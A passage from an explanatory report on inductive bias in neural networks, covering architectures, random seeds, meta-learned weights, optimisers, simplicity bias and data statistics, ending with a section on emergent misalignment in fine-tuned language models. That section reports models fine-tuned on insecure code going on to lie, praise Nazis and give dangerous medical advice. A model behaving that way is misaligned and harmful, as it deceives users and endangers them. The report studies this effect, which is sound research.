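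Only one network followed sentence structure in both tasks, with medians of 99 and 94 per cent. It combines words into phrases in the order given by the sentence's parse tree, and also produces its output along a tree. The network is biased towards the structural rule but can still learn the word-order rule, and did so perfectly when the training data included questions that only the word-order rule could explain.

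It is harder to say whether the architecture caused the preference, because the tree network needs a correct parse tree for every sentence, including the test sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested the tree-shaped computation and the correct trees separately. When they gave the tree network trees of one fixed shape, its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent. When they marked the correct parse with brackets in the input to an ordinary GRU, it scored 35 per cent on questions and 0 on tenses. The preference required both tree-shaped computation and correct trees, and the trees are as much information about the sentence as they are part of the network. Another network, designed to build its own implicit trees, scored 5 per cent on both tasks, so designers' intentions are evidently a poor guide to an architecture's bias.

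### Random seeds and the length of training

In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the random seed determined the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The SRN with content-based attention had a median of 64 per cent on the disputed questions, but individual runs ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. Changing only the seed could move this network's result across most of the range that separated the architectures.

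Whether a transformer follows word order or sentence structure depends partly on when training stops. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that transformers followed word order. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) proposes that they learn sentence structure long after their accuracy on ordinary sentences has stopped improving. (Such late improvement on new inputs is called grokking.) *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes the same change with longer training. The rule a transformer favours may also depend on the training objective, because the 2021 experiments trained networks to map one sentence to another, while the 2023 experiments trained them to predict the next word.

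Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on question formation from 50 seeds. Every run reached 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On some mixtures of training data, the runs that stabilised ended near either 100 or 0 per cent on questions where the two rules give different answers, so each had adopted one rule almost completely. Other runs kept switching between the rules, although their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady. The mixture affects how often each outcome occurs, but for a given mixture, the seed determines which one a run reaches.

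The same split appears in tasks outside grammar. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs formed one cluster of successes and another of failures. As the networks grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could easily mistake this jump for a sudden change in what the architecture can learn. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not create them.

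This makes single-run comparisons of architectures unreliable. Suppose architecture A learns the main-clause rule in 60 per cent of runs and architecture B in 40 per cent (invented numbers). If we train each once, they learn different rules 52 per cent of the time, and in almost a third of those cases B is the one that learns the main-clause rule. An architecture's bias between two such rules is better described by a probability, which takes many runs to estimate. Even a median across runs can mislead, because it can be 100 per cent when 49 runs out of 100 fail.

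### Replacing an architecture's bias with learned starting weights

Meta-learning trains the starting weights instead of drawing them at random with a seed. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* compares 430 meta-trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. Meta-training adjusted their starting weights on practice tasks so that a single training step on a new task would lead to lower error. The experiment tested 16 sizes of each architecture, selected the best by its results on validation tasks, and repeated the process for ten seeds.

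One task was to learn a concept such as "feature 1 is absent and feature 3 is present" from a few labelled objects. There are 16 possible objects, which differ in colour, shape, size and pattern. Another task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and had to classify new examples of the same characters, so guessing would give 5 per cent accuracy. The table compares 200 ordinary training steps from random weights with one step from learned weights. The concept scores are for networks given ten labelled objects as images.

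| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 77.5% | 93.5% | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional | 84.2% | 93.7% | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% | 11.9% | 89.6% |

On concepts, the gap between the best and worst architecture fell from 6.7 to 1.1 points. Some of this is because gaps usually narrow as accuracy nears 100 per cent, but the worst architecture's error rate also fell from 1.4 to 1.2 times the best one's. With only five labelled objects, the gap shrank from 8.2 to 3.5 points, but the ratio of error rates fell only from 1.29 to 1.25.

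After meta-training, the transformer nearly matched the convolutional network on characters, but the LSTM did not. The difference between the best and worst architectures was about 65 points before meta-training and 69 after. The convolutional network also depended less on which alphabets it was trained on. When trained only on ancient alphabets, its accuracy on unfamiliar alphabets fell by about 5 points, while the transformer's fell by about 34.

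The last task was to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy samples. All the architectures did fairly well on even divisors after training on odd ones, but they failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40 after training on 1 to 20, with mean squared errors above 50. Starting from learned weights could even be worse than starting from random ones. An LSTM given a sample for every integer in the range had an error of 113 after one step from its learned weights, against 38 after one ordinary step from random weights. Its predictions resembled the functions it was trained on, even though the samples clearly fit a different one.

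### What remains of architectural bias

The study concludes that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. However, its method, Meta-SGD, learns how far and in which direction to move each weight, as well as the initial weights. In the regression example with two weights, the initial weights and the relative scale of the steps together determined which solution gradient descent found, so the learned step sizes may account for part of this result. Meta-learning only the initial weights, with the step size fixed, would have isolated their effect better.

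Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that two architectures have acquired the same bias. Two networks that each label 85 per cent of objects correctly could still disagree on as many as 30 per cent. Comparing their answers object by object would show whether they had learned the same concepts, which would be easy with only 16 objects.

Still, the concept results are good evidence that no useful bias is exclusive to one architecture. Convolution isn't necessary for learning to recognise images from few examples if a transformer with suitable starting weights can do it too. But the transformer got this advantage from data, through 10,000 or more rounds of practice. Architecture and data are therefore partial substitutes, which makes it even harder to determine how much each contributes.

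The architecture still has a substantial role. It determines the bias of a network that starts from random weights. It affects how easily a given bias can be learned, since architectures that did well from random weights also tended to do better after meta-training. On characters, it determined how well the learned bias worked when the practice tasks matched the test poorly. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning from learned weights, so the architecture's bias at random initialisation may be a poor guide to the model's bias.

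### Changing the optimiser

Most theoretical work on optimiser bias concerns gradient descent, but developers of large models generally use other optimisers. One recent example is Muon, which DeepSeek adopted for its V4 model. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the disadvantages that come with its speed.

The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 1, gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first. The optimiser Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and moves equally far along both. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent therefore learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the others one by one, with a delay proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. A simplified version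 of Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same rate, so it skips the series of simpler solutions that gradient descent passes through.

To test whether the choice of optimiser affects which function a network learns, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit. A network could fit the training labels using either the digit or the pixel. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit. Networks trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and networks trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. In both cases, a simple classifier could recover either feature from the last hidden layer, so the optimiser changed how much the network relied on each feature, not whether it detected them.

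As the pixel became brighter, SGD relied on it more, and the ranking eventually reversed, with Muon doing better on images without the pixel. The comparison across brightnesses uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, which nobody could identify in practice without such images. But the reversal fits the theory, in which SGD learns the strongest signal in the data.

The experiment also shows why researchers should choose a measure of simplicity before they see the result. SGD followed the digit when the pixel was dim, but a preference for short descriptions would predict that it follows the pixel, because the pixel rule only requires a list of ten positions. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the relative strengths of the two features, but they had no independent way to measure strength in a nonlinear network. They assumed plausible curves for the strengths and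 compared the resulting predictions with the networks' behaviour.

The next task concerned shared structure. A linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to send the same answers to seven outputs. All the routes passed through one hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network was also right on the other 35.

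Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the network could also count in steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, nearly as well as in steps of 2. When trained with Muon or either of two versions of Adam, it could not. The result held when they withheld a different step or added attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). However, SGD lost its advantage when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and when they added layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain. SGD also performed poorly when they made the heads smaller.

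Since language models normally have all the features that removed SGD's advantage, we can learn little from the experiment about how Muon affects them. It does show that an optimiser's effect can depend on the loss and the architecture even when the data stay the same. Results about SGD are also hard to apply to large models. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with SGD, because training becomes unstable.

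### Whether one transformer design suits every task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the transformer's inductive bias suits almost any task, as its spread to text, images and speech might suggest. They did this by tuning transformers to particular tasks. As in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, they tuned the activation functions on one dataset and froze them for new networks, which they trained on the same task and on others. In some versions they also tuned part of the attention mechanism. They tuned the activation functions on a different part of the data from the one used to train the weights, and shared the same functions across several networks with different seeds.

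The experiments used eight small algorithmic tasks, including addition, copying and recognising balanced brackets, with results averaged over six seeds. On four-digit addition and on nested arithmetic, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On some tasks, the standard transformer's results varied greatly between seeds, and tuning removed most of this variation. Few of the benefits carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the tuned networks did worse than the standard one on tasks they were not tuned for.

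The differences were much smaller for prose and computer code. On a collection of simple children's stories, tuning raised a two-layer network's next-token prediction accuracy from 63.7 to 64.3 per cent. Curves tuned on one language dataset also worked about as well on the others. The standard design therefore seems close to a good design for language, but less so for algorithms.

Not all of these effects are inductive bias in the strict sense. One task was to memorise a table, which has no unseen inputs, so tuning could only make the network fit the data faster or with fewer weights. In the comparisons across algorithmic tasks, Teney and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed number of steps, between 150 and 3,000 depending on the task, so the results reflect speed as well as generalisation. The copying task tests generalisation more directly. The standard transformer failed completely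 on sequences longer than those in training. A version with a different way of encoding positions did somewhat better, and tuning its curves improved it further. But the curves were tuned on sequences of up to 15 symbols, while the weights were trained on sequences of at most 10, so some information about longer sequences entered through the architecture.

Teney and colleagues tuned each network for a single task and did not search for curves that would suit several tasks at once, so the results also do not prove that algorithms and language need incompatible biases.

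### Whether enough data erases architectural differences

The best-known evidence that data can compensate for a weak architectural bias comes from image recognition. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and lack most of the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they did worse than convolutional networks after training on a moderately large collection of images, but matched or overtook them after training on a far larger one. Bachmann and colleagues (2023) later extended the argument to fully connected networks. Teney and colleagues cite this work as evidence that architecture can matter less at larger scale. They also cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which small design differences had little effect on language models.

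Their own experiments had more mixed results. They tuned an activation function on a two-layer model, then used it in language models with 91 to 162 million weights, trained on web text. Compared with the standard GeLU, it lowered the validation loss by 0, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.04 in models with 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12 layers respectively. A reduction of 0.04 means that the model gives the correct next token about 4 per cent more probability on average. These results show no sign that the benefit disappears as models grow, though the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. In other experiments, the advantage of the tuned activation functions did shrink as training went on. More training and larger networks may therefore have opposite effects on architectural differences, so a claim about "scale" is hard to test unless it separates the two.

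The effect of more data is clearer for starting weights, where in one experiment both more data and a larger model removed a difference that had depended on the random start. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further from 80 such starts. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs failed to produce answers in the required format and scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs gave valid answers. A model three times as large gave valid answers in every run when questions made up only 10 per cent of the text.

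But the added data in this experiment taught the skill that Zhao and colleagues were testing. Adding questions that fit both the main-clause rule and the word-order rule might not have the same effect, because they don't favour either rule. Two architectures trained only on such questions could both reach 100 per cent on ordinary test questions and still differ on questions like the one about the zebras. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, training on questions that fit only one rule removed the difference. The ordinary GRU and the tree network then both chose the right auxiliary every time, whichever rule the data supported.

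The results on image recognition mostly concern test accuracy on familiar kinds of input, so they don't show that data remove the differences between architectures on other kinds. A direct test would train several architectures on increasing amounts of ambiguous data, using many seeds for each, and record how often each architecture adopts each rule. None of the experiments described here did this. Qin and colleagues came closest, with transformers that had identical ordinary accuracy but adopted opposite rules, though they used only one architecture for each task.

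## Experiments that change the data or task

The random-label experiment changed the data but not the networks. Test accuracy fell to chance, so good generalisation on photographs requires labels that are related to the images. The experiment doesn't show that such labels are enough, because every network in it was of a kind already known to work on photographs. To find out, we have to vary both the data and the learner's bias in the same experiment, and check whether the effect of changing one depends on the other.

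Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with yes/no functions of seven bits, like the 128-row table used earlier in this report. They wanted to separate the effects of architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions, and experimenters can control how simple or complex the data is by choosing which function supplies the labels. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and applied a standard compression method, which gives repetitive strings low scores.

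### Changing a network's prior

Many earlier studies had found that random networks favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues point out that researchers usually couldn't weaken this preference much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good performance. To address this, they used tanh activations and varied σ, the spread of the random starting weights, from 1 to 8. Similar inputs stay similar when σ is small, but when it is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime. A random network with σ = 8 therefore computes complicated functions much more often than one with σ = 1.

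Mingard and colleagues changed the distribution of starting weights and kept the network at ten layers of 40 units, although they describe the prior as determined by the architecture. They estimated each prior by drawing 100 million sets of weights. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 rows, stopped each run as soon as the network fitted all 64, and tested it on the other 64.

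On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks. Their advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The function that the σ = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks tended to learn functions more complex than it. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues included a learner that chooses uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training data. It got about half of the unseen rows wrong however simple the target was.

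### Why a weaker preference fails

The σ = 8 network still has a simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Even this is too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

With σ = 1, the probability of an individual function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity. This cancels the doubling in the number of functions, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability instead fell by a factor of only 2^0.8 per bit, each level of complexity would be 2^0.2 times as likely as the level one bit below it, and a random network would be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to have a complexity of 130 bits as one of 30. One can therefore predict very little about what a network will learn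 from the fact that it has a simplicity bias, unless one also knows how strong the bias is compared with the number of complex alternatives.

Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. With 100 training examples, all the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising it further made the uniform learner steadily worse but hardly affected the σ = 1 network. In 10,000 samples, the functions that fitted the data all had a complexity of about 70 or less on their scale for the σ = 1 network, and about 70 or more for the σ = 8 network. A strong preference for simple functions thus made the restriction unnecessary, as Wilson argues in general.

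### Predicting the outcome of SGD

The most important part of the study is a prediction of what SGD will learn, made from two quantities that don't involve SGD. By Bayes' rule, averaged over training sets of m examples, the probability of ending with a function f should be roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m

Here P(f) is the prior and ε(f) is the share of the 128 rows on which f disagrees with the target. The second factor is the likelihood, the chance that m random examples all miss f's errors. A function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 rows fits 64 examples with probability (15/16)^64, or about 1.6 per cent. (This treats the examples as independent draws. For 64 different rows the exact figure is about 0.3 per cent, so the formula is rough when the training set covers half the table.)

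There are too many functions to do this one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. At each level, they averaged the likelihood of the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied it by the probability that a random network has that complexity. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five gave similar predictions. The likelihood depends on the target and the number of examples but not on the network, so they used the same likelihood curve for σ = 1 and σ = 8 and changed only the prior. They compared the predictions with the complexity of the functions that SGD found, using 1,000 starts and training sets. The predictions captured the main trends for both networks, three targets and several training set sizes.

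This is good evidence that bias and data can be separated in the Bayesian sense. Such a separation requires that one prior, measured without any data, keep working when the data change. It did here, and the same likelihood also kept working when the prior changed.

The agreement is coarse, though, because many functions of equal complexity can fit the same 64 rows and disagree on the others, and the comparison doesn't test whether SGD finds each of them as often as the prior implies. Which of two particular behaviours a network learns could depend on this. Mingard and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the training error reached zero, which leaves out the later stage in which Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved networks that already fitted every example. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD can add useful biases of its own, but they are explaining why networks with so many weights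 generalise at all, not why one well-tuned network does better than another.

Changing σ changes the starting point of SGD as well as the prior, so the σ = 8 network might have done badly because training went wrong. Large starting weights had severely impaired SGD in one version of Peleg and Hein's comparison. That explanation is less likely here because the prediction has no term for SGD and still matched the σ = 8 results.

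The evidence from images is only qualitative, because the problems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the likelihood, so they had no numerical prediction to compare with the results. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, fully connected networks generalised worse as σ or the number of layers increased. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or a half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of their advantage.

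### Tasks that simplicity does not suit

The seven-bit experiment does not show whether real tasks resemble its simple targets or its complex ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for practical tasks on which a preference for simple functions is harmful. They tuned activation functions to each dataset, as in their later work on transformers, and compared the resulting fully connected networks with ReLU networks. They measured a network's complexity by adding up all the rises and falls in its output along straight lines between training inputs.

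Tuning the activation function hardly improved image classification. When tuning started from ReLU, the function became very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant that many researchers already use. When it started from zero, the function became a small wave that looked nothing like ReLU but worked about as well.

They then gave the networks the same images but had them output the class number as a single quantity, so a picture of a 7 should produce 7. ReLU networks did much worse at this, and tuned functions now helped. The table shows the share of test images for which the output was closest to the right class number. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

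| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Tuned on MNIST | 79.7% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 18.2% |
| Tuned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Tuned on SVHN | 61.0% | 73.2% | 54.1% | 19.2% |
| Tuned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 22.6% |
| Tuned on all four | 76.2% | 72.8% | 45.0% | 17.4% |

The function tuned on house numbers beats ReLU by 11 points on house numbers and loses to it by nearly 16 on handwritten digits, so no ranking of the activation functions holds for all four datasets. The better networks in this task also computed more complex functions, whereas accuracy and complexity were unrelated in classification. We can't attribute this difference to the task alone, because predicting a single number also meant changing part of the learner, with a different output layer and squared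 error as the training loss.

On 16 tabular datasets, such as records of electricity prices, ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees. Teney and colleagues suspected this was because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, whereas a small change to a photograph rarely does. Tuned activation functions closed the gap, and a separate tuned function for each column sometimes made the networks more accurate than the trees. The complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between datasets and was low for some.

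These results are strong evidence that ReLU's bias is a poor match for some tasks, but weaker evidence that its bias towards simplicity is the reason. Teney and colleagues tuned the functions for accuracy and measured complexity afterwards. On SVHN, ReLU networks and tuned networks of equal complexity had different accuracies, so the tuning must also have changed something that their measure of complexity doesn't detect. They acknowledge this and say that complexity is only one dimension of a network's bias.

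In one of their experiments, two rules fitted the training data, because each image was a collage of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph and either part was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and scored no better than chance on test images where only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then tuned one activation function on validation images with informative digits and another on validation images with informative photographs. Each function made the network rely more on the corresponding part of the collage. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the digits again. The activation function changed how soon the networks adopted the simpler rule, and choosing when to stop training requires images that distinguish the two rules.

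One bias can suit a whole family of tasks. On 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks had an average accuracy of 19.9 per cent. Activation functions tuned on one task averaged 54 per cent across all 22, and a single function tuned on all of them reached 61.5 per cent. In their 2026 experiments with transformers, Teney and colleagues also found that the standard design suited natural language better than computer code. We learn by experiment which tasks belong to the same family.

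### The same problem at a different angle

Changing the task usually also makes it harder or easier, which complicates any comparison. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by rotating the data. Their examples are points in a high-dimensional space. In one plane of this space, the points of one class lie on a circle and those of the other class lie on a larger circle around it. Every other direction contains only random noise. Rotating the plane preserves all the distances between points, so the task itself becomes neither harder nor easier.

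A plain fully connected network with enough units can learn to separate the circles at any angle. ResNet18, a much larger standard image network, seldom generalises when the angle is chosen at random. It succeeds when both axes of the plane lie in directions that its architecture favours. If one axis lies outside those directions, the network lowers its training error by fitting noise in the favoured directions, and then fails on new points. This result is a real counterpart to the invented example of shuffled photographs.

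Movahedi and colleagues found the favoured directions by measuring how strongly an untrained network's output responds to a small change of the input in each direction, averaged over random starting weights. They found that, at the start of training, these sensitivities change according to the covariance of the data (how much the inputs vary in each direction and how they vary together) projected onto the network's existing sensitivities. Suppose the data vary equally in two directions, but the untrained network responds to only one of them. Training will start to reshape the function along that direction and leave the other almost untouched. The function also changes little along a direction the network responds to if the data don't vary in it.

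This makes it possible to measure the match between bias and data before training. Their analysis covers only the start of training, in simple networks. They hypothesise that the directions stay fixed for the rest of training, and report that experiments on artificial data and CIFAR-10 support this.

### The same rules with more data

Even when the source of the data stays the same, adding more examples can change which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then the corrections. The total cost in bits is

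L + N × c

where L is the length of the rule and c is the average cost of the corrections per label. A learner that minimises this total will use a short, inaccurate rule when N is small, and change to a longer and more accurate one when N is large enough to repay the extra length.

Suppose colour predicts the label correctly for 89 per cent of images and digit shape for 97 per cent. Correcting the errors then takes about 0.5 bits per label for the colour rule and 0.2 for the shape rule. If the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule 1,000, the total description lengths are equal at N = 900/0.3 = 3,000 images. The colour rule gives the shorter total below 3,000 images, and the shape rule does above that.

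Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort coloured MNIST digits into small and large numbers. The images came from several artificial environments, each with a different relationship between colours and labels. In some experiments, the images also carried a watermark from a set of patterns specific to their environment. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the shape of the digit when they had more. In a second set-up, they relied on shape when they had fewer examples and on the watermarks once they had enough to learn all the patterns. The watermarks predicted the training labels better but would be useless in a new environment, so here additional data made the networks less reliable. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks changed rules had a correlation of 0.976. However, the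 networks changed rules gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The success of these predictions depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule. They shuffled all the other features so that only one was informative, trained the same kind of network on growing amounts of this data, and added up its excess errors until it had learned the rule. A simple rule is therefore one that this network learns from few examples. They measured the lengths before the test, so the predictions could have failed. But the lengths depend jointly on the architecture, the optimiser and the images, so another network could rank the same rules differently. The theory can be used to predict what a given learner will do on a new mixture of features, but not to identify which component of the learner is responsible.

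If two rules fit the training data equally well, c in the formula is the same for both, so the difference between their totals stays the same as N grows. The learner therefore ends up with the shorter rule, however much more data of the same kind it receives. The Bayesian equation has the same consequence.

### The statistics of natural images

Some writers think that the emphasis on networks is misplaced, and that much of the explanation lies in the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) argues this for images. In classical learning theory, the data can come from any distribution, including ones that make learning hopeless, but real images come from a very unusual one. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, except at the edges of objects. Patterns of light and dark also have much the same statistics at every scale, as two researchers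 found in the 1990s by photographing woodland. And few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog, so most examples are well away from the boundary between classes.

Batterman and Woodward think networks succeed by learning correlations among groups of three or more pixels. They draw on Refinetti and colleagues, who propose that networks trained with SGD first use the average of each class, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later correlations among larger groups. Refinetti and colleagues tested this with artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that reproduced its statistics up to a certain order. Batterman and Woodward describe the results as somewhat preliminary.

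A referee objected that one could describe the same facts as a restriction on the network. If SGD is biased towards smooth functions and images happen to be smooth, we could credit the bias for the network's generalisation. Batterman and Woodward reply that the networks in the random-label experiment had the same bias whichever labels they were given, so wherever we locate the bias, whether it helps the network generalise depends on the data.

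This reply is correct, but the same reasoning also applies to the learner. Mingard and colleagues kept the simple targets fixed and changed the learner. The uniform learner remained at chance on targets that the σ = 1 network predicted well, so structure in the data doesn't help a learner that has no bias toward it. ResNet18 failed in the same way on rotated circles that a plain network could separate. The data explain why a network can learn photographs but not noise, while the bias explains why it can learn photographs when a uniform choice among the functions that fit the training data could not.

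Teney and colleagues closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on tabular data by changing the networks' activation functions. *ReLU* networks therefore need structure that tables lack, but neural networks in general do not. Batterman and Woodward cite the poor results of neural networks on tables as a sign that networks need the kind of structure found in images, which shows how easily an effect of the network's design can be attributed to the data.

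The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because Batterman and Woodward themselves conclude that generalisation depends on how well the functions a network prefers match the features of the data. They add that no ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex can be right for every domain, and that preferring simplicity helps only to the extent that it encodes facts about the domain. Others are more optimistic about how widely one bias can apply. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that the datasets on which deep learning succeeds share statistical properties, which would partly explain why a single method can work on seemingly unrelated datasets. Both views allow for a bias that works on many tasks, provided those tasks have something in common.

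### Precise interactions without shares

For seven-bit functions, the interaction between bias and data is understood well enough to predict roughly how complex a function SGD will find, given any prior and any target. But how much of the network's success is due to its bias still has no single answer, because it depends on which targets are counted. By the no-free-lunch theorems, the σ = 1 network, the σ = 8 network and the uniform learner all have the same expected error on unseen rows when averaged over all 3 × 10^38 targets. An analysis of variance that weighted every target equally would therefore find that the prior had no average effect, even though on simple targets it makes the difference between good predictions and guesses. An analysis confined to simple targets would find a large effect.

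The same calculation can be done with measured accuracies for the activation functions of Teney and colleagues. ReLU and the function tuned on SVHN were each tested on MNIST and SVHN, giving four accuracies. If the two datasets are weighted equally, the choice of activation function accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in accuracy, the dataset for 69 per cent and the interaction for 30 per cent. If SVHN gets nine tenths of the weight, the activation function's share rises to about 25 per cent with the same four accuracies.

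A table of accuracies covers only the combinations that someone has tried. Predicting the accuracy of a new combination requires measures of the bias and the data that can be combined in advance, as the prior and the likelihood can for seven-bit functions. Teney and colleagues say it is still an open problem to predict, before any training, how well an architecture suits a dataset.

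## How fine-tuned language models extend what they were trained on

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, then post-train it to be an assistant that answers requests. What the model learned in these stages acts as inductive bias in any later fine-tuning. Earlier training also acted as inductive bias in the meta-trained networks, but experimenters had designed those earlier tasks, whereas nobody knows in detail what a language model learned from its pretraining text.

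A small linear model can show how earlier learning affects the spread of a new behaviour. Suppose the model's tendency to give harmful medical advice is 3·u + 1·v, where u is a weight that acts on every topic and v is a weight that acts only on medical questions. Pretraining set the multipliers 3 and 1. The fine-tuning examples are all medical and require a total of 10. Gradient descent from u = v = 0 moves in the direction (3, 1) and ends at u = 3 and v = 1. The tendency on other topics is 3·u = 9, so nine tenths of the change spreads. If pretraining had set the multipliers to 1 and 3 instead, training would have ended at u = 1 and v = 3, and only a tenth would have spread. The optimiser, the fine-tuning data and the form of the model are the same in both cases. A real network isn't linear, but this model roughly describes the effect of small changes to its weights.

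### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for computer code, paired with replies that always contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws and was not warned about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

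At least two behaviours fit the training examples equally well, because all the examples concern code. A model could write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, or it could misbehave whatever the request. As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. The starting weights and training method were the same, so the comparison shows that the insecure code caused the misbehaviour, but it does not explain why the model extended it beyond code.

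The extension was also far from complete, as the fine-tuned model still answered most questions normally. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known misalignment rate, about 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

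Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which again became misaligned, and with 12 open models of up to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model separately on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds, and had it complete 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure code with both seeds. Three others were worse with only one seed. Larger models tended to be more affected (a correlation of 0.67), but models of different sizes often differ in architecture, pretraining text and post-training, so any of these may explain the correlation instead.

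Other fine-tuning data can have a stronger effect. Edward Turner and colleagues built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers to questions outside the training domain 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that their susceptibility covers almost the full range of its measure. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently less susceptible. A single rate of emergent misalignment would therefore be a poor description of language models as a group.

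The length of training matters too. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, when its alignment scores did not yet differ significantly from those of the model trained on secure code. Over the seven runs in which open models became misaligned, the average was also 93 per cent. The narrow skill thus came mostly before the general misbehaviour, with the same data, starting weights and optimiser. (A difference too small for the test to detect may already have existed at the earlier step.)

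### Why the general solution can be easier to learn

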